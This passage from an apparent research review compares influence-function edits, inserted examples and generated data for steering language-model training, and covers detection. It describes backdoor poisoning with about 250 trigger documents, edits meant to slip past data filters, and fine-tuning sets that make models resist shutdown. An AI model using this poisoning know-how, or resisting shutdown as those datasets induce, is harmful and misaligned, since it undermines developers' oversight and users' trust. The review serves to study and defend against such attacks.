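| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC lowered misalignment by 6.6 points, but removing random examples lowered it by 4.8. With roughly 800 answers per model, the 1.8-point gap could easily be due to chance. The judge did far better because it could read the examples and recognise bad financial advice.

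Paulo and colleagues gave influence scores a harder but in some ways fairer test, because every example in their main dataset was bad career advice and the task was to find the ones that mattered most. Removing a random 20% barely changed the misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. Each result is an average over 12 runs, which makes the small differences more credible. Influence scores can therefore provide information that harmfulness ratings do not, but a drop of five points is modest for removing a fifth of the data.

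The choice of f may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Paulo and colleagues used an f that compares several answers to the same question, rising with the misaligned ones and falling with the aligned ones. Features that all the answers share, such as giving advice in English, then largely cancel. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that influence scores based on a single test answer tend to favour training examples with similar words. They replaced the gradient of the answer with the gradient of an internal direction that represents a concept, such as "evil", and found the responsible examples more reliably on four datasets.

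### Why two studies seem to disagree

Luo and colleagues found influence scores useful for choosing examples, while Rosser and Lee found them little better than chance, though their experiments differ in several ways.

| | Luo and colleagues | Rosser and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Abstention and safety refusal | Seven habits of an assistant, including refusal |
| Main intervention | Rewriting, compared with deletion and doubling | Removal |
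| Share of examples changed | 2.5% | 10% and 25% |
| Starting point | Four base models | OLMo 3 7B after mid-training |
| Where selection clearly beat chance | Rewriting | Removal of refusal |

Luo and colleagues' results on removal mostly agree with Rosser and Lee's. Both found that deleting influential examples did no better than deleting random ones. Luo and colleagues got their positive result by rewriting examples, whereas the only rewriting Rosser and Lee tried was stripping out bold markers.

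The choice of behaviour probably matters just as much. Abstention and refusal depend on a recognisable type of question, so a method can find those questions and change the answers, but bold text can appear in an answer to almost anything. Refusal was also the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could remove, which suggests that Luo and colleagues happened to choose two of the easier targets.

The model's starting point also matters. Before their experiment began, Rosser and Lee's model, OLMo 3, had already learned from Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and responses that was part of its mid-training data. Luo and colleagues used a version of the same collection for fine-tuning. Rewriting the examples with the highest influence scores for one of the stubborn behaviours, such as presenting both sides, would be a direct way to settle the question, but neither group did this.

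### Could developers use edits to repair a model?

Developers already change training data to fix specific faults. Goodfire offers tools that examine a preference dataset before training, predict which behaviours it will strengthen and identify the examples responsible. Ai2 (2026), which develops OLMo, describes how Goodfire traced part of a loss of safety in OLMo to pairs whose preferred response complied with a harmful request. Goodfire reports that its interventions restored the lost refusals and kept most of the gains in general ability.

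Other faults were harder to fix. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) reports only partial success against invented web links and against flattery of users who propose nonsensical theories of physics. It tested filtering the data, adding a temporary instruction to the prompts, shifting the model's activations and adjusting the reward, but not rewriting. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these tools, reports that filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence. Goodfire names targeted rewriting of data as a promising next step.

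Rewriting also preserves data that filtering would discard. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes training a robot planner on a teacher model's responses, some of which relied on information that the planner would not have. Excluding those responses gave a success rate of 55.2%, and rewriting them gave 64.6%. The rewritten dataset was almost 50% larger than the filtered one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewriting.

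Rosser and colleagues present Infusion as an attack, but they write that their results also matter for defenders. In principle, a developer could choose an f that measures safe behaviour and compute small edits that raise it. Their paper does not test this, and no study here compares small calculated edits with rewriting on the same examples. For text, the indirect evidence favours rewriting. Infusion's edits to stories rarely changed the model's preferred word and left at least some of the text garbled, while rewriting by Luo and colleagues changed visible behaviour in four larger models. But Luo and colleagues also changed a larger share of the data and pursued a different kind of target, so the gap in results overstates the difference between the methods.

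Rewriting also suits a developer because colleagues can check a corrected answer far more easily than a string of odd substitutions. Calculated edits have the advantage of requiring only a measure of the wanted behaviour, not a good answer to each question. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works best when it is clear what the new answer should say.

The two approaches could also be combined. Luo and colleagues recomputed influence scores after rewriting, keeping the model, f and the curvature fixed, and the scores of the bottom-scoring examples changed from negative to positive. Scoring a rewritten answer this way takes only one new gradient, so a developer could have a language model write several corrections for each chosen example and keep the one with the highest predicted effect. Luo and colleagues used the scores only to explain their results, not to choose among rewrites.

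## How does editing compare with inserting or generating new data?

Someone who can alter 100 training pictures could instead replace them with 100 explicit examples of the behaviour they want. Someone could also use a language model to write new training text. Both options are simpler than calculating edits, so small edits are worthwhile only if they work about as well or avoid some drawback of the alternatives.

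### Edited pictures and mislabelled copies

Rosser and colleagues also tested insertion in the CIFAR-10 experiments that compared Infusion with random noise. In one baseline, they replaced the most influential training picture with a copy of the test photograph under its target label, such as a car labelled "ship". In a stronger one, they replaced the 100 most influential pictures with such copies. These replacements kept the training set the same size, but also removed pictures that worked against the target.

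Infusion's 100 faint edits raised the target's probability much more than inserting one copy of an explicit example did, and in some experiments about as much as inserting 100 copies. Rosser and colleagues therefore call Infusion competitive with direct insertion. But in their appendix's comparison on identical photographs and targets, the 100 copies did better overall. Rosser and colleagues did not test 2, 10 or 50 copies, so nobody knows how many copies would match the effect of the edits.

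The influence formula shows why a copy is so hard to beat. The loss on the photograph with the label "ship" is −log p(ship), which is −f, so its gradient is −∇θf. The predicted gain from adding one copy is then

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta f$$

A copy of the photograph pushes the parameters in the ideal direction, because no other gradient of equal size gives a larger gain if we measure size with the same inverse curvature. An edit can only approximate that direction with faint changes to other pictures.

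Each additional copy changes the classifier less, because the gradient shrinks as the classifier assigns more probability to the wrong label. Large differences in odds also look small when expressed as probabilities near 1. If the edits raise the target probability to 0.95 and the copies raise it to 0.999, the two methods look almost equal, although the odds are 19 to 1 and 999 to 1. This may be true of some of the experiments in which Infusion performed about as well as 100 copies.

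This evidence suggests that inserting examples of the behaviour is the better option for an editor who doesn't mind showing it openly. Infusion has the advantage of keeping the labels correct and the photograph out of the training set.

### How many inserted documents does a language model need?

For text, the best evidence on insertion comes from much larger models than Infusion's. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

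The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each position. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. Using 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 12 billion tokens | About 260 billion tokens |
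| Tokens in the 250 documents | About 420,000 | About 420,000 |
| Share of the training data | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

The larger model saw over 20 times as much clean text, but this did not dilute the effect. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model with added examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor had similar success in runs with very different shares of added examples, once the model had seen the same number of them. In fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

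This result may help explain Infusion's weak results on stories. Infusion changed about 1,900 tokens, roughly 220 times fewer than Souly and colleagues added for their largest model, though as a share of the retraining data it changed about a hundred times as many. If the absolute number matters most, Infusion changed very little data.

However, a constant number of poisoned documents may not be enough for every behaviour. A backdoor is an easier target than Infusion's swap of "bee" for "cat" because no clean document counteracts a trigger phrase, just as none counteracted the secret prompts of Bouaziz and colleagues. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

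*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies a behaviour more like a preference between two words. The researchers added text in the form of public discussions that favoured one of two entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, the favoured entity won 55.3% of comparisons without the added text, 58.3% when the text made up 0.001% of the tokens, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. This looks more like a gradual shift than a backdoor that either works or doesn't. The effect at a given share was roughly stable across model sizes, although larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning.

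General damage to a model follows a different pattern. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the share of training data that is corrupted.

### Rewarding each generated text

Insertion requires someone to write an example of the wanted behaviour, and some objectives are easy to measure but hard to demonstrate. For instance, nobody knows which encyclopedia articles would make a model's weights smaller. With Dataset Policy Gradient (DPG), Thrush and colleagues train a text generator to produce data that meets such objectives.

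Let γ be the generator's parameters and π_γ(x) the probability that it writes the text x. The aim is to solve

$$\max_\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi_\gamma}\big[f(A(D))\big]$$

where D is a dataset of generated texts and A trains the target model on it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would generate a dataset, train a model on it, measure f and use the result as the reward. But then a thousand texts share one number, and a useful text gets the same reward as the useless ones beside it. The generator would need a great many datasets to sort them out, each with its own training run. Thrush and colleagues estimate that this could take thousands of times as much computation as a typical reinforcement-learning problem for a language model.

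DPG instead gives each text its own reward, the metagradient of its training weight:

$$r_i=\left.\frac{\partial f(A(w,D))}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}$$

The separate reward for text i is the rate at which f would rise if that text counted slightly more in training. As a small example, take the line through the origin fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2), and let f be its prediction at x = 5. A single reward for the whole dataset would give all three points 3.93, while separate rewards would give them 0.08, 0.31 and −0.38. A generator that had proposed these points and was trained on the separate rewards would learn to propose more points like the second and fewer like the third.

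In the experiments, the generator starts as Llama 3.2 Instruct, a language model with 1 billion parameters, and its prompt asks it to rephrase Wikipedia articles. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator writes four paraphrases of each article in a batch.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on all the paraphrases, each with a weight of 1.
3. The algorithm computes the derivative of f with respect to every weight, using the metagradient method of Engstrom and colleagues.
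4. The generator becomes more likely to write paraphrases that earned higher rewards than others of the same article, and less likely to write the rest.
5. The algorithm discards the trained copy, and the next round begins with another fresh one.

The fourth step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. GRPO compares paraphrases of the same article, so a paraphrase gets no credit merely for coming from a useful article.

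### Why the reward is approximately right

The reward concerns a text's weight, but the generator can only change how often it writes each text. Thrush and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, changing how often a text appears has nearly the same effect as changing its weight.

Suppose the generator's parameters move from γ₀ to γ. Instead of sampling new texts, one can keep the old ones and give each the weight

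$$w_i=\frac{\pi_\gamma(x_i)}{\pi_{\gamma_0}(x_i)}$$

so that a text that has become twice as likely counts double. By the chain rule, the slope of f at the starting point γ₀ is then

$$\nabla_\gamma f=\sum_i r_i\,\nabla_\gamma\log\pi_\gamma(x_i)$$

DPG makes this update, apart from the adjustments in GRPO. On average, it therefore follows the exact slope of a substitute objective, F′, in which texts change weight. The proof has to show that this slope is close to that of the real objective, F, in which texts change frequency.

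With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), doubling a text's weight and doubling its frequency give the same average training step, but doubling the weight makes the steps noisier. Suppose a text appears in a step with probability p and pushes some parameter by an amount v. Either change makes the average push 2pv. The average squared push is 4pv² with double weight and 2pv² with double frequency, because doubling the size of a push quadruples its square.

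The proof bounds the effect of this difference. It approximates training by a continuous process with a steady drift and random noise. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate valleys, the drift never pushes two runs apart, and only the difference in noise can separate them. Similar runs end with similar values of f, and two smooth functions that have nearly equal values throughout a region also have nearly equal slopes inside it. The result is

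$$\|\nabla F-\nabla F'\|=O\big(\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2}+\sqrt{\eta T}\big)$$

where η is the step size, B the number of texts in each training step, and T the number of steps. Small steps and large batches reduce the error, and longer training increases it.

The theorem also assumes bounded gradients and a generator whose probabilities change smoothly with its parameters. Two of its conditions fail in the experiments, because the loss of a neural network is not convex and the successful runs used the optimiser Adam instead of SGD. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam. For now, the theorem is a reason to expect the method to work, but the evidence that it works on language models comes from the experiments.

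### Drawing in a model's weights

Thrush and colleagues chose strange targets on purpose, to see how precisely generated text can control a model. In the first experiment, they tried to draw a QR code in the weights of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. They picked a block of 21 by 21 weights in its final layer and assigned one square of the code to each weight. A square got one colour if its weight rose during training and the other colour if it fell. With Yⱼ = 1 for a weight that should rise and −1 for one that should fall, the objective was

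$$f=-\frac{1}{441}\sum_{j=1}^{441}\ln\big(1+e^{-20\,Y_j\,\Delta\theta_j}\big)$$

In each round, the generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases and GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps. After 200 rounds, training on the generator's text produced a code that a scanner could read. Random changes would match only about half of the code's 441 squares. The code is visible only to someone who subtracts the original weights from the new ones. At the step size used, each weight can have moved by only about 0.0005.

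This was a single run, and its settings imply that the generator saw the same 24,576 articles in every round. Thrush and colleagues did not test the generator on new articles in this run, but they did in a smaller version of the experiment, which drew the number 67 in a block of 6 by 7 weights. They also varied how many training steps they differentiated through, while keeping the total number of generated texts the same. The final test was always 96 steps of training on paraphrases of unseen articles.

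Only the version with Adam and all 96 steps got every square right, and it did so on a second attempt with a different sample of articles, after the first came close. Versions with 8 steps or 1 step were generally less stable, though the advantage of more steps was modest. The paraphrases still read more or less like encyclopedia text, but the printed samples contain factual errors, and one contains a reply from the generator that no article was visible.

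Another objective was to shrink the final layer's weights, measured by their Euclidean norm. Again, only DPG with Adam made reasonable progress, and with a single differentiated step it soon stopped improving. The change in the norm was small. Here the generator stopped paraphrasing, and by the end of training it wrote long strings of unrelated words. DPG has no built-in requirement that the text make sense, so whether it stays readable depends on the target.

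### Learning a language and a secret string

In the next experiments, it was clearer what the generator should write. The goal was to lower the target model's loss on German, Spanish, French or Italian translations of LAMBADA, a collection of story passages. The target model was another copy of Llama 3.2 Instruct, and each reward came from a single training step on 1,024 paraphrases. The articles and the prompt were in English, and the prompt did not mention translation.

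With Adam, the generator learned to write in the right language in all four cases. In the printed Spanish samples, it switched from encyclopedia articles to fiction before it changed language. Simpler rewards did not work. When Thrush and colleagues rewarded text that a language classifier recognised as Spanish, the generator briefly wrote broken Spanish and then repeated a few words about years over and over. A classifier recognises such repetition as Spanish, but training on it would teach a model little about Spanish stories, so a reward based on training a model on the text should be harder to exploit.

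They then trained the target model on 10 million tokens of generated text, far more training than the single step used for the rewards, and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on passages held back for testing.

| Training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Paraphrases from the untrained generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
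| DPG with SGD | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| DPG with Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| LAMBADA passages in that language | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The last row is a kind of insertion baseline, because those passages are explicit examples of what f measures. Training on them directly worked better in every language, just as 100 mislabelled copies worked better than 100 edited pictures. The comparison is slightly unequal because Thrush and colleagues tuned the training settings for the real passages but used fixed settings for the generated text.

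The last target was a 32-character identifier of random digits and letters. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings, so the generator could not have found it by chance. But a text that contains part of the string helps the target model a little, which lets the reward guide the search. A sample from round 109 is a row of zeros with hyphens in roughly the right places. By round 159 long pieces of the identifier were correct, and by round 209 the generator wrote all of it. With SGD, or with one reward per dataset, the generator never learned any part of the identifier.

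In the language and identifier experiments, DPG generated text in the right language and the identifier itself, which is roughly what a person would have inserted. When an explicit example exists, a person can supply it without reinforcement learning. DPG is most useful for targets like the QR code, where nobody could write the right text by hand.

### Why Adam worked and SGD did not

With a single step of SGD, the reward is the dot product of gradients, which Thrush and colleagues note is a common approximation to an influence function. Adam adds further terms to the reward, even after one step.

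Adam's update rule suggests why these terms could matter. Let gⱼ be the average gradient for parameter j over the whole batch, and gᵢⱼ the gradient from text i alone. In Adam's first step, parameter j moves by about −ηgⱼ/√(gⱼ² + e), where e is a tiny constant that Thrush and colleagues set to 10⁻⁹. Differentiating with respect to the weight of text i gives

$$r_i\approx-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j c_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}\,g_{ij},\qquad c_j=\frac{e}{(g_j^2+e)^{3/2}}$$

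With SGD, every cⱼ is 1. With Adam, cⱼ is about 1 for a parameter whose average gradient is 0.001, and about 32,000 for one whose average gradient is zero. This is because Adam's first step moves nearly every parameter by the same distance, and giving one text slightly more weight can reverse a parameter's direction only if the other texts' pushes on it nearly cancel out. Adam's reward therefore favours texts that move these balanced parameters in the right direction, while SGD's reward gives credit for changes that make no difference under Adam.

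This would fit the QR code especially well, since the code depends only on which direction each weight moves. But this covers only the first step, and how much it matters in practice depends on how many parameters are close to balanced.

Thrush and colleagues conclude that researchers should revisit results on influence functions, which usually ignore the optimiser and the training path. This is reasonable, but their experiments don't directly test Infusion's formula. The dot product in their SGD runs leaves out the inverse curvature that EK-FAC supplies. In the weight experiments, they also changed the optimiser both when computing rewards and when testing the data, so the failure with SGD could come from either change. Schioppa and colleagues found that adjusting influence scores for BERT's optimiser made their predictions worse. However, they were predicting the effect of many steps, while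 DPG with Adam worked even with one.

SGD also failed less completely than Thrush and colleagues suggest when they write that data from generators trained with it did not make the target model do well on f. In their test, those data cut Spanish perplexity from 204 to 54, even though the generator had not learned to write Spanish.

### Data that carries a trait without showing it

Generated data that nobody has optimised can also change a model in unexpected ways. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed any output that contained anything but numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these lists became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile in models with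 public weights. It depended on the prompt and on how many parameters LoRA added, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. With the system prompt used in training, one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9% before fine-tuning, but with no system prompt it mentioned them in only 13%. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes them, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applies. Unlike DPG, subliminal learning needs no derivatives, but it can only pass on a trait that a teacher model already has or can imitate.

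### Several methods on the same behaviours

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, came closest to trying several approaches on the same targets. They looked for small fine-tuning datasets that read like ordinary training data but cause an unrelated behaviour. Their eight targets included resisting shutdown, becoming distressed when a user is hostile, and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Each dataset had about 150 prompts with responses, and they tested it by fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They produced candidates with four methods:

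- *Evolution.* A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, generates data from them, and revises the descriptions that score best after a real fine-tuning run.
- *DPG.* A generator rewrites the responses in real training examples. The objective compares the log-probability of answers that show the behaviour with that of neutral answers, much as Infusion's objective compares "cat" with "bee".
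- *Phantom transfer.* A model that has been told to adopt the trait answers ordinary prompts, and a filter removes answers that hint at it.
- *Logit-linear selection.* This keeps existing examples whose responses become more likely when a model is told to adopt the trait.

A second, stricter judge model found that 6,575 of the 9,119 candidates raised the target behaviour above its normal rate. Evolution and DPG consistently found datasets that looked natural and whose effects were hard to guess. Phantom transfer did best on preferences, such as favouring academic careers. Logit-linear selection made only one dataset for each of the eight behaviours, and four of those datasets passed.

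Ye and colleagues say their comparison is not a fair one, because they gave the methods different amounts of computation and tuning. The effects were often modest, and with some datasets they did not reappear when the researchers fine-tuned again. The comparison also did not include Infusion or plain insertion of examples that show the behaviour.

The success of evolutionary search weakens one argument for DPG. Thrush and colleagues dismissed using one reward per dataset because it would take too much compute, but evolutionary search uses that kind of score. This is feasible because each dataset is tiny and the method searches over short descriptions instead of learning which of 98,304 texts contributed to the score.

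### Can the approaches be ranked?

No published study appears to have tested small edits, explicit insertion and optimised generation on the same target. The main results for each are below.

| | Small calculated edits | Inserted examples | Text generated by DPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A similar model, a sample of its data, and the ability to change existing examples | The ability to add or replace examples | The target model or a copy, its optimiser, and control of a training stage |
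| Computing cost | One trained model, its approximate curvature, and gradients for the training set | Almost none | Repeated training and differentiation, for up to 200 rounds in the QR experiment |
| Number of examples | 100 pictures or stories | 1 or 100 pictures; 250 documents | 1,024 texts per round for languages; 98,304 for the QR code |
| Readability | Pictures look unchanged; at least some stories are garbled | The behaviour is in plain view | From near-normal paraphrases to strings of unrelated words |
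| Strength on text | Changed the preferred word at 0.1% of positions | Reliable backdoors in models with up to 13 billion parameters | Cut Spanish perplexity from 204 to 31 |
| What researchers have shown | Reliable shifts for single photographs, weak ones for text | A near-constant number of documents is enough for simple backdoors | Precise control of weights, and learning a language from rewards alone |

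The three figures in the row on text measure different things, so they don't show that small edits are the weakest method. Only Infusion had to outweigh many contrary examples. The backdoors had none to overcome, and in the QR experiment DPG generated all of the text in its training stage.

The methods also place different limits on the data. Infusion kept the original stories and changed about a tenth of each one, while the other methods could use any text. The results come after different amounts of training, from a single step in Infusion's language experiments to a full pretraining run in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

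The CIFAR-10 experiment avoids most of these problems because every method used the same network, photographs and targets, and changed at most 100 training pictures. Researchers could run a similar comparison for text by adapting Infusion's story experiment. They could keep its model, objective and last 1,000 training steps, but replace the 100 edited stories first with 100 handwritten ones that use "cat" where "bee" belongs, and then with 100 written by a DPG generator. Also testing 1, 10 and 1,000 handwritten stories would show how many explicit examples it takes to match the effect of the calculated edits.

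## Do the effects last, reach other models, and can they be detected?

Infusion's main image results come from conditions that favour the method. The network repeated only its last pass through the training data, it had the same architecture as the network used to compute the edits, and nobody screened the images. Real training runs are usually longer, architectures vary, and some developers filter their data.

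### Longer training on the edited data

Rosser and colleagues tested how long the effect lasts by varying how much of the training they repeated. They computed the edits from the trained network as before, but restarted training from earlier and earlier checkpoints, so the network trained on the edited data for between one and ten passes. The rise in the target's probability generally shrank as the retraining got longer.

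They suggest that a longer run gives the network more chance to recover from the edited data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the edited pictures stay in the training set, so a network that repeats all ten passes sees each of them ten times instead of once. In the line-fitting example, further training strengthened the effect of an edit, from 46% of its final value after one step to 96% after five.

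Unlike the line-fitting model, a network has curvature that varies with its parameters. An influence estimate uses the gradients and curvature at one checkpoint, and the network stays fairly close to that checkpoint during a single further pass. Early in training, the network responds to a picture quite differently, so pixel changes that push the finished network towards "ship" may push the early one in an unrelated direction. Schioppa and colleagues also found that small differences between runs can compound. By the end of a long run, the network may have reached parameters that the first-order estimate does not describe.

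Small edits do not have to fade in this way. Those of MetaPoison and *Witches' Brew* changed the answers of networks trained from scratch.

### Later training on other data

An edit to a language model's pretraining data also has to outlast fine-tuning on different text. Rosser and colleagues did not test this, and they see no good evidence that today's attacks would last through a complete pretraining run or the training that follows it. They add that an attacker needs only one combination that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them. They also cite earlier research in which backdoors planted in 0.001% of the pretraining data persisted through alignment training. But backdoors persist more easily than other edits because fine-tuning data rarely contains their triggers.

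A shift in the parameters fades faster in directions of higher curvature. Suppose an edit moves the parameters in a direction with curvature h, and the model then trains on other data for K steps of size η. Each step multiplies the shift by 1 − ηh, so about e^(−ηKh) of it remains at the end. With η = 0.1 and K = 1,000, about 90% of the shift remains if h is 0.001, but less than 0.01% remains if h is 0.1.

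Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, build this decay into an influence formula. Their method, SOURCE, divides a training run into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. For a model trained in two stages, the predicted effect of doubling the weight of a first-stage example z is

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac{1}{n_1}\;e^{-\eta_2K_2H_2}\;\big(I-e^{-\eta_1K_1H_1}\big)H_1^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

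where n₁ is the number of first-stage examples and the other subscripts refer to the stages. Reading from the right, the formula takes the example's gradient, works out how large a shift it builds up during the first stage, and then applies the decay during the second. With a single stage that runs to convergence, both exponentials drop out and the ordinary influence function remains. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also points out that methods of this family do not need the model to have converged.

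Bae and colleagues ran SOURCE with six checkpoints from each training run, which takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC. They tested its predictions on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters by removing groups of training examples, retraining and comparing the results. SOURCE's advantage was clearest on networks stopped after three passes through the data and on networks trained on two datasets in turn. An ordinary influence function cannot separate the two stages of that training.

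Rosser and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this approach to compute edits that survive fine-tuning, but leave this to future work. Bae and colleagues removed examples rather than editing them, so their results do not show that the approach would work for edits. The approach also requires some knowledge of the later training, which Infusion's attacker does not control. A developer who edits their own data has that knowledge.

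### From one network design to another

To test whether the edits transfer between models, Rosser and colleagues added a second image classifier, a simple convolutional network (CNN). They ran 300 experiments, using three photographs for each of the 100 combinations of true class and target class. They computed edits with the original ResNet and with the CNN, and tested each set on both networks.

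Edits computed with a CNN or a ResNet worked consistently on the same kind of network. Their effect on the other kind was weak and varied a lot between combinations, though edits generally transferred better from the CNN to the ResNet than the other way round. Rosser and colleagues often saw the target's probability rise by 0.2 to 0.5 in these cross-tests, compared with at most 0.1 for random noise in their earlier experiment.

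However, the heatmaps show only the best result for each combination of classes, which makes transfer look more common than it is. If edits carried over for a random 20% of photographs, the best of three would show a success in 49% of the squares (1 − 0.8³). The experiment shows that transfer is possible, but not how often it happens. The two networks also used different optimisers (SGD for the ResNet and Adam for the CNN), so the asymmetry may have nothing to do with their design.

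Rosser and colleagues infer from these results that one altered dataset could affect several independently trained models. But they describe the transfer as weak and occasional, which is a better guide to how likely this is.

### From one language model to its relative

Thrush and colleagues ran a different kind of transfer test on DPG. In the language experiments, they computed the rewards from one training step in the JAX library, but the final test trained on 10 million tokens in PyTorch. They also trained Llama 3.2 Base, the version without instruction tuning, which was not used to compute the rewards. The table shows its perplexity on the translated stories.

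| Text used to train Llama 3.2 Base | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 163.0 | 65.1 | 89.3 |
| Paraphrases from the untrained generator | 89.5 | 144.8 | 59.5 | 82.8 |
| DPG with SGD | 61.3 | 33.6 | 30.6 | 53.7 |
| DPG with Adam | 35.0 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 24.0 |
| LAMBADA passages in that language | 30.4 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 18.7 |

In all four languages, the text from DPG with Adam lowered perplexity by a larger factor on the Base model than on the Instruct model (8.1 versus 6.6 in Spanish). The text evidently did not depend on quirks of the model that supplied the rewards.

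This was an easy test, though, because the two models share a design and most of their training, and Spanish text would help almost any language model predict Spanish. Drawing a QR code in particular weights is a much more specific target, and Thrush and colleagues tried it only on GPT-2.

### Would a filter catch the edits?

Rosser and colleagues argue that edited data may get past filters because it need not resemble the target behaviour. They mention perplexity filters, which discard text that has a low probability under a language model, and toxicity classifiers. They did not run either on their edited data.

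The argument is convincing for toxicity classifiers, since a children's story with a few odd words about bees contains nothing toxic. It is much weaker for perplexity filters, because the edits replaced about one token in ten and left at least some stories garbled. Suppose a story has 190 tokens with an average loss of 1.5, and 19 of them change to tokens with a loss of 10. Its perplexity rises from 4.5 to 10.5, even if the odd words do not make the words after them harder to predict. A filter strict enough to remove such stories would also remove some unusual human writing, so the filter's usefulness depends on how varied the clean data is.

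The image edits leave no such visible trace, and the labels are correct. Fluent text can also carry an unwanted trait. In the original research on phantom transfer, which Rosser and colleagues cite, model-written data got past every data-level defence the researchers tried.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

If inspection fails, a developer can start from the behaviour and work backwards. Influence functions seem well suited to this, but Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, found that plain EK-FAC scores often failed to identify poisoned pictures. Their alternative needs one test picture that the attack has affected, and looks at how the scores change when that picture changes:

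1. Compute how strongly each training picture supports the wrong answer.
2. Give the test picture a random different label, alter it by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and compute the scores again.
3. Repeat this with several alterations.
4. Flag the training pictures whose support drops sharply almost every time.
5. Retrain without the flagged pictures.

The method relies on poisoned pictures losing their influence once the test picture is no longer linked to the wrong label, while the scores of clean pictures show no consistent trend.

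Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class set CIFAR-100, with three attacks on each. Two add a trigger pattern and change labels. The third, *Witches' Brew*, makes faint edits and keeps the correct labels, as Infusion does. After retraining, the attack's success rate was below 5% in all six cases, compared with three for plain EK-FAC.

The method found only 19% of the pictures edited by *Witches' Brew* in CIFAR-10 and 62% in CIFAR-100, but removing the pictures it flagged stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues removed only the edited pictures that the method had missed, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that a few of the edited pictures cause nearly all of the attack's effect.

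That conclusion needs another control that removes only the edited pictures the method found. The flagged set also contained many clean pictures, some of which may have helped the attack. On CIFAR-10, only 3.3% of the flagged pictures had been edited, so the method removed roughly 100 edited pictures and more than 2,800 clean ones. Removing the clean pictures did little damage to accuracy, which was 91.0%, compared with 92.2% when Li and colleagues removed only the missed pictures.

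Nobody appears to have tried Delta-Influence on Infusion's edits. It would require someone to notice the misclassified car first, and Infusion changes the model's answer for only one photograph. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes another limit, which is that someone who audits an open model may have no access to its training data.

Later work has made tracing much faster. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, drop the curvature correction, compute gradients only for the last four blocks of a language model, and compress each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. They processed all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

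They first tested the method on two models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The method scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code by how closely their gradients matched those of the model's harmful answers. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. The signal is real, but for Qwen it is far too weak to identify individual examples.

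Reddy and colleagues then removed the 20% of the large dataset that best matched a set of unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to GCG, an automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards. Removing these examples worked better than removing ones chosen by a language-model judge. In Rosser and Lee's test on financial advice, by contrast, the judge did far better than EK-FAC. The bad financial advice was obvious to any reader, while the examples that weaken safety here often look harmless. Reddy and colleagues studied ordinary data, not data altered to avoid detection.

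### Records of where data came from

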